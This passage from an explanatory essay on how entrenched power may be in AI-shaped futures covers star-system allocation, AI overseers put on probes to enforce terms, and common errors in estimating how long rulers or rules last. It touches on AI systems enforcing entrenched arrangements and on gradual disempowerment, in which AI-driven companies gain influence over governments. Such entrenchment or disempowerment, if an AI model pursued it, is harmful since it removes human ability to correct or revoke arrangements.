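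The post suggests forbidding sales, or allocating only the nearest star systems now and the rest in later rounds. It notes that the plan's supplement discusses releasing 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. If the federation did this, the ten buyers would begin with just over 5% of the total instead of more than half. But with later rounds, people could make copies of themselves to claim more, and somebody would have to stop the first owners from taking the rest.

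Leases are another option. Marginal Revolution's *How to allocate space rights?* (2024) quotes a proposal from Lowe, a writer on property rights in space, for temporary rights to plots. Holders would keep their profits but pay rent, with a partial rebate if, for example, their use of the plot helped reduce poverty. To make distant holders pay, the federation could put an AI overseer on every probe before it leaves, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses.

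With such overseers, the table would need new entries. If the overseers obeyed each elected government, the buyers would keep their stars only as long as the government allowed. If the overseers enforced the original terms of sale forever, those terms would become as entrenched as the ownership. The federation would have to choose between these two options before the probes left.

### Common errors

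Suppose the ageless president has ruled for fifty years, and his supporters take this as proof that he will rule forever. In a discussion of *Against immortality*, one participant worries that perhaps 2% of dictators could work out how to keep power for a thousand years or more, and that data on past leaders are too thin to show it. Imagine 100 new ageless dictators, of whom two are secure, with a 0.1% chance of losing power each year, and the rest have a 6% chance. After fifty years, about six are still in power, and any given one of them has only a 30% chance of being secure. After a century that chance is 90%, but even a secure dictator has only a 50% chance of lasting another 693 years. You can usually recognise the supporters' error because the only evidence offered is the length of the reign, with no account of what would stop the next coup or invasion.

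People can also change the level of detail during an argument. If one of the ten star owners sells to thousands of small buyers and the ten lose their majority, somebody who called their ownership permanent may reply that private owners still hold every star, but that is a different claim. Sales can't end private ownership, so on the same assumptions its half-life is about 13,900 years, twice as long as for the original claim. A reader can catch the switch by asking which event would have proved the original claim wrong and whether it has now happened.

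Rulers could be entrenched under the machine-enforced constitution even if the governing party changes every few years. Suppose one company maintains the AI systems and advises every party, much like the oligarchs in the scenario from 80,000 Hours. The 16% hazard would then apply only to the people in office. A warning sign would be that the company's contract stays the same through five changes of power, even though both parties campaign against it.

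A fourth mistake is to say that people can't do something when they merely won't. The president could abdicate, and leaving this out would make his rule look more secure than it is. The federation's later governments, by contrast, may want the stars back and be unable to take them. We can tell the two cases apart by asking what would happen if the person or government changed their mind tomorrow. AI might also turn unwillingness into inability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that people or countries could use it to make commitments they can't later revoke. If the president built his machines to refuse any order to close a newspaper, including his own, criticism would no longer depend on his permission.

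The rows of a table cannot be combined as if they were independent. In the first future, the figures assume that half of all possible successors would repeal the law on criticism, so the chance that the president falls and the law ends in the same year is about one in 1,000. Multiplying the president's 0.2% by the law's 2% gives only one in 25,000. Adding the two hazards to find the chance that at least one ends is also wrong, because it double-counts the years in which both end.

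The links can be more complicated than this. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that companies replacing people with AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would bring them still more wealth. Rulers, rules, values and ownership could then all change in the same direction within a few years, even if each had looked fairly secure on its own. An assessor can find the simpler links by listing what could end each feature and looking for causes that appear more than once.
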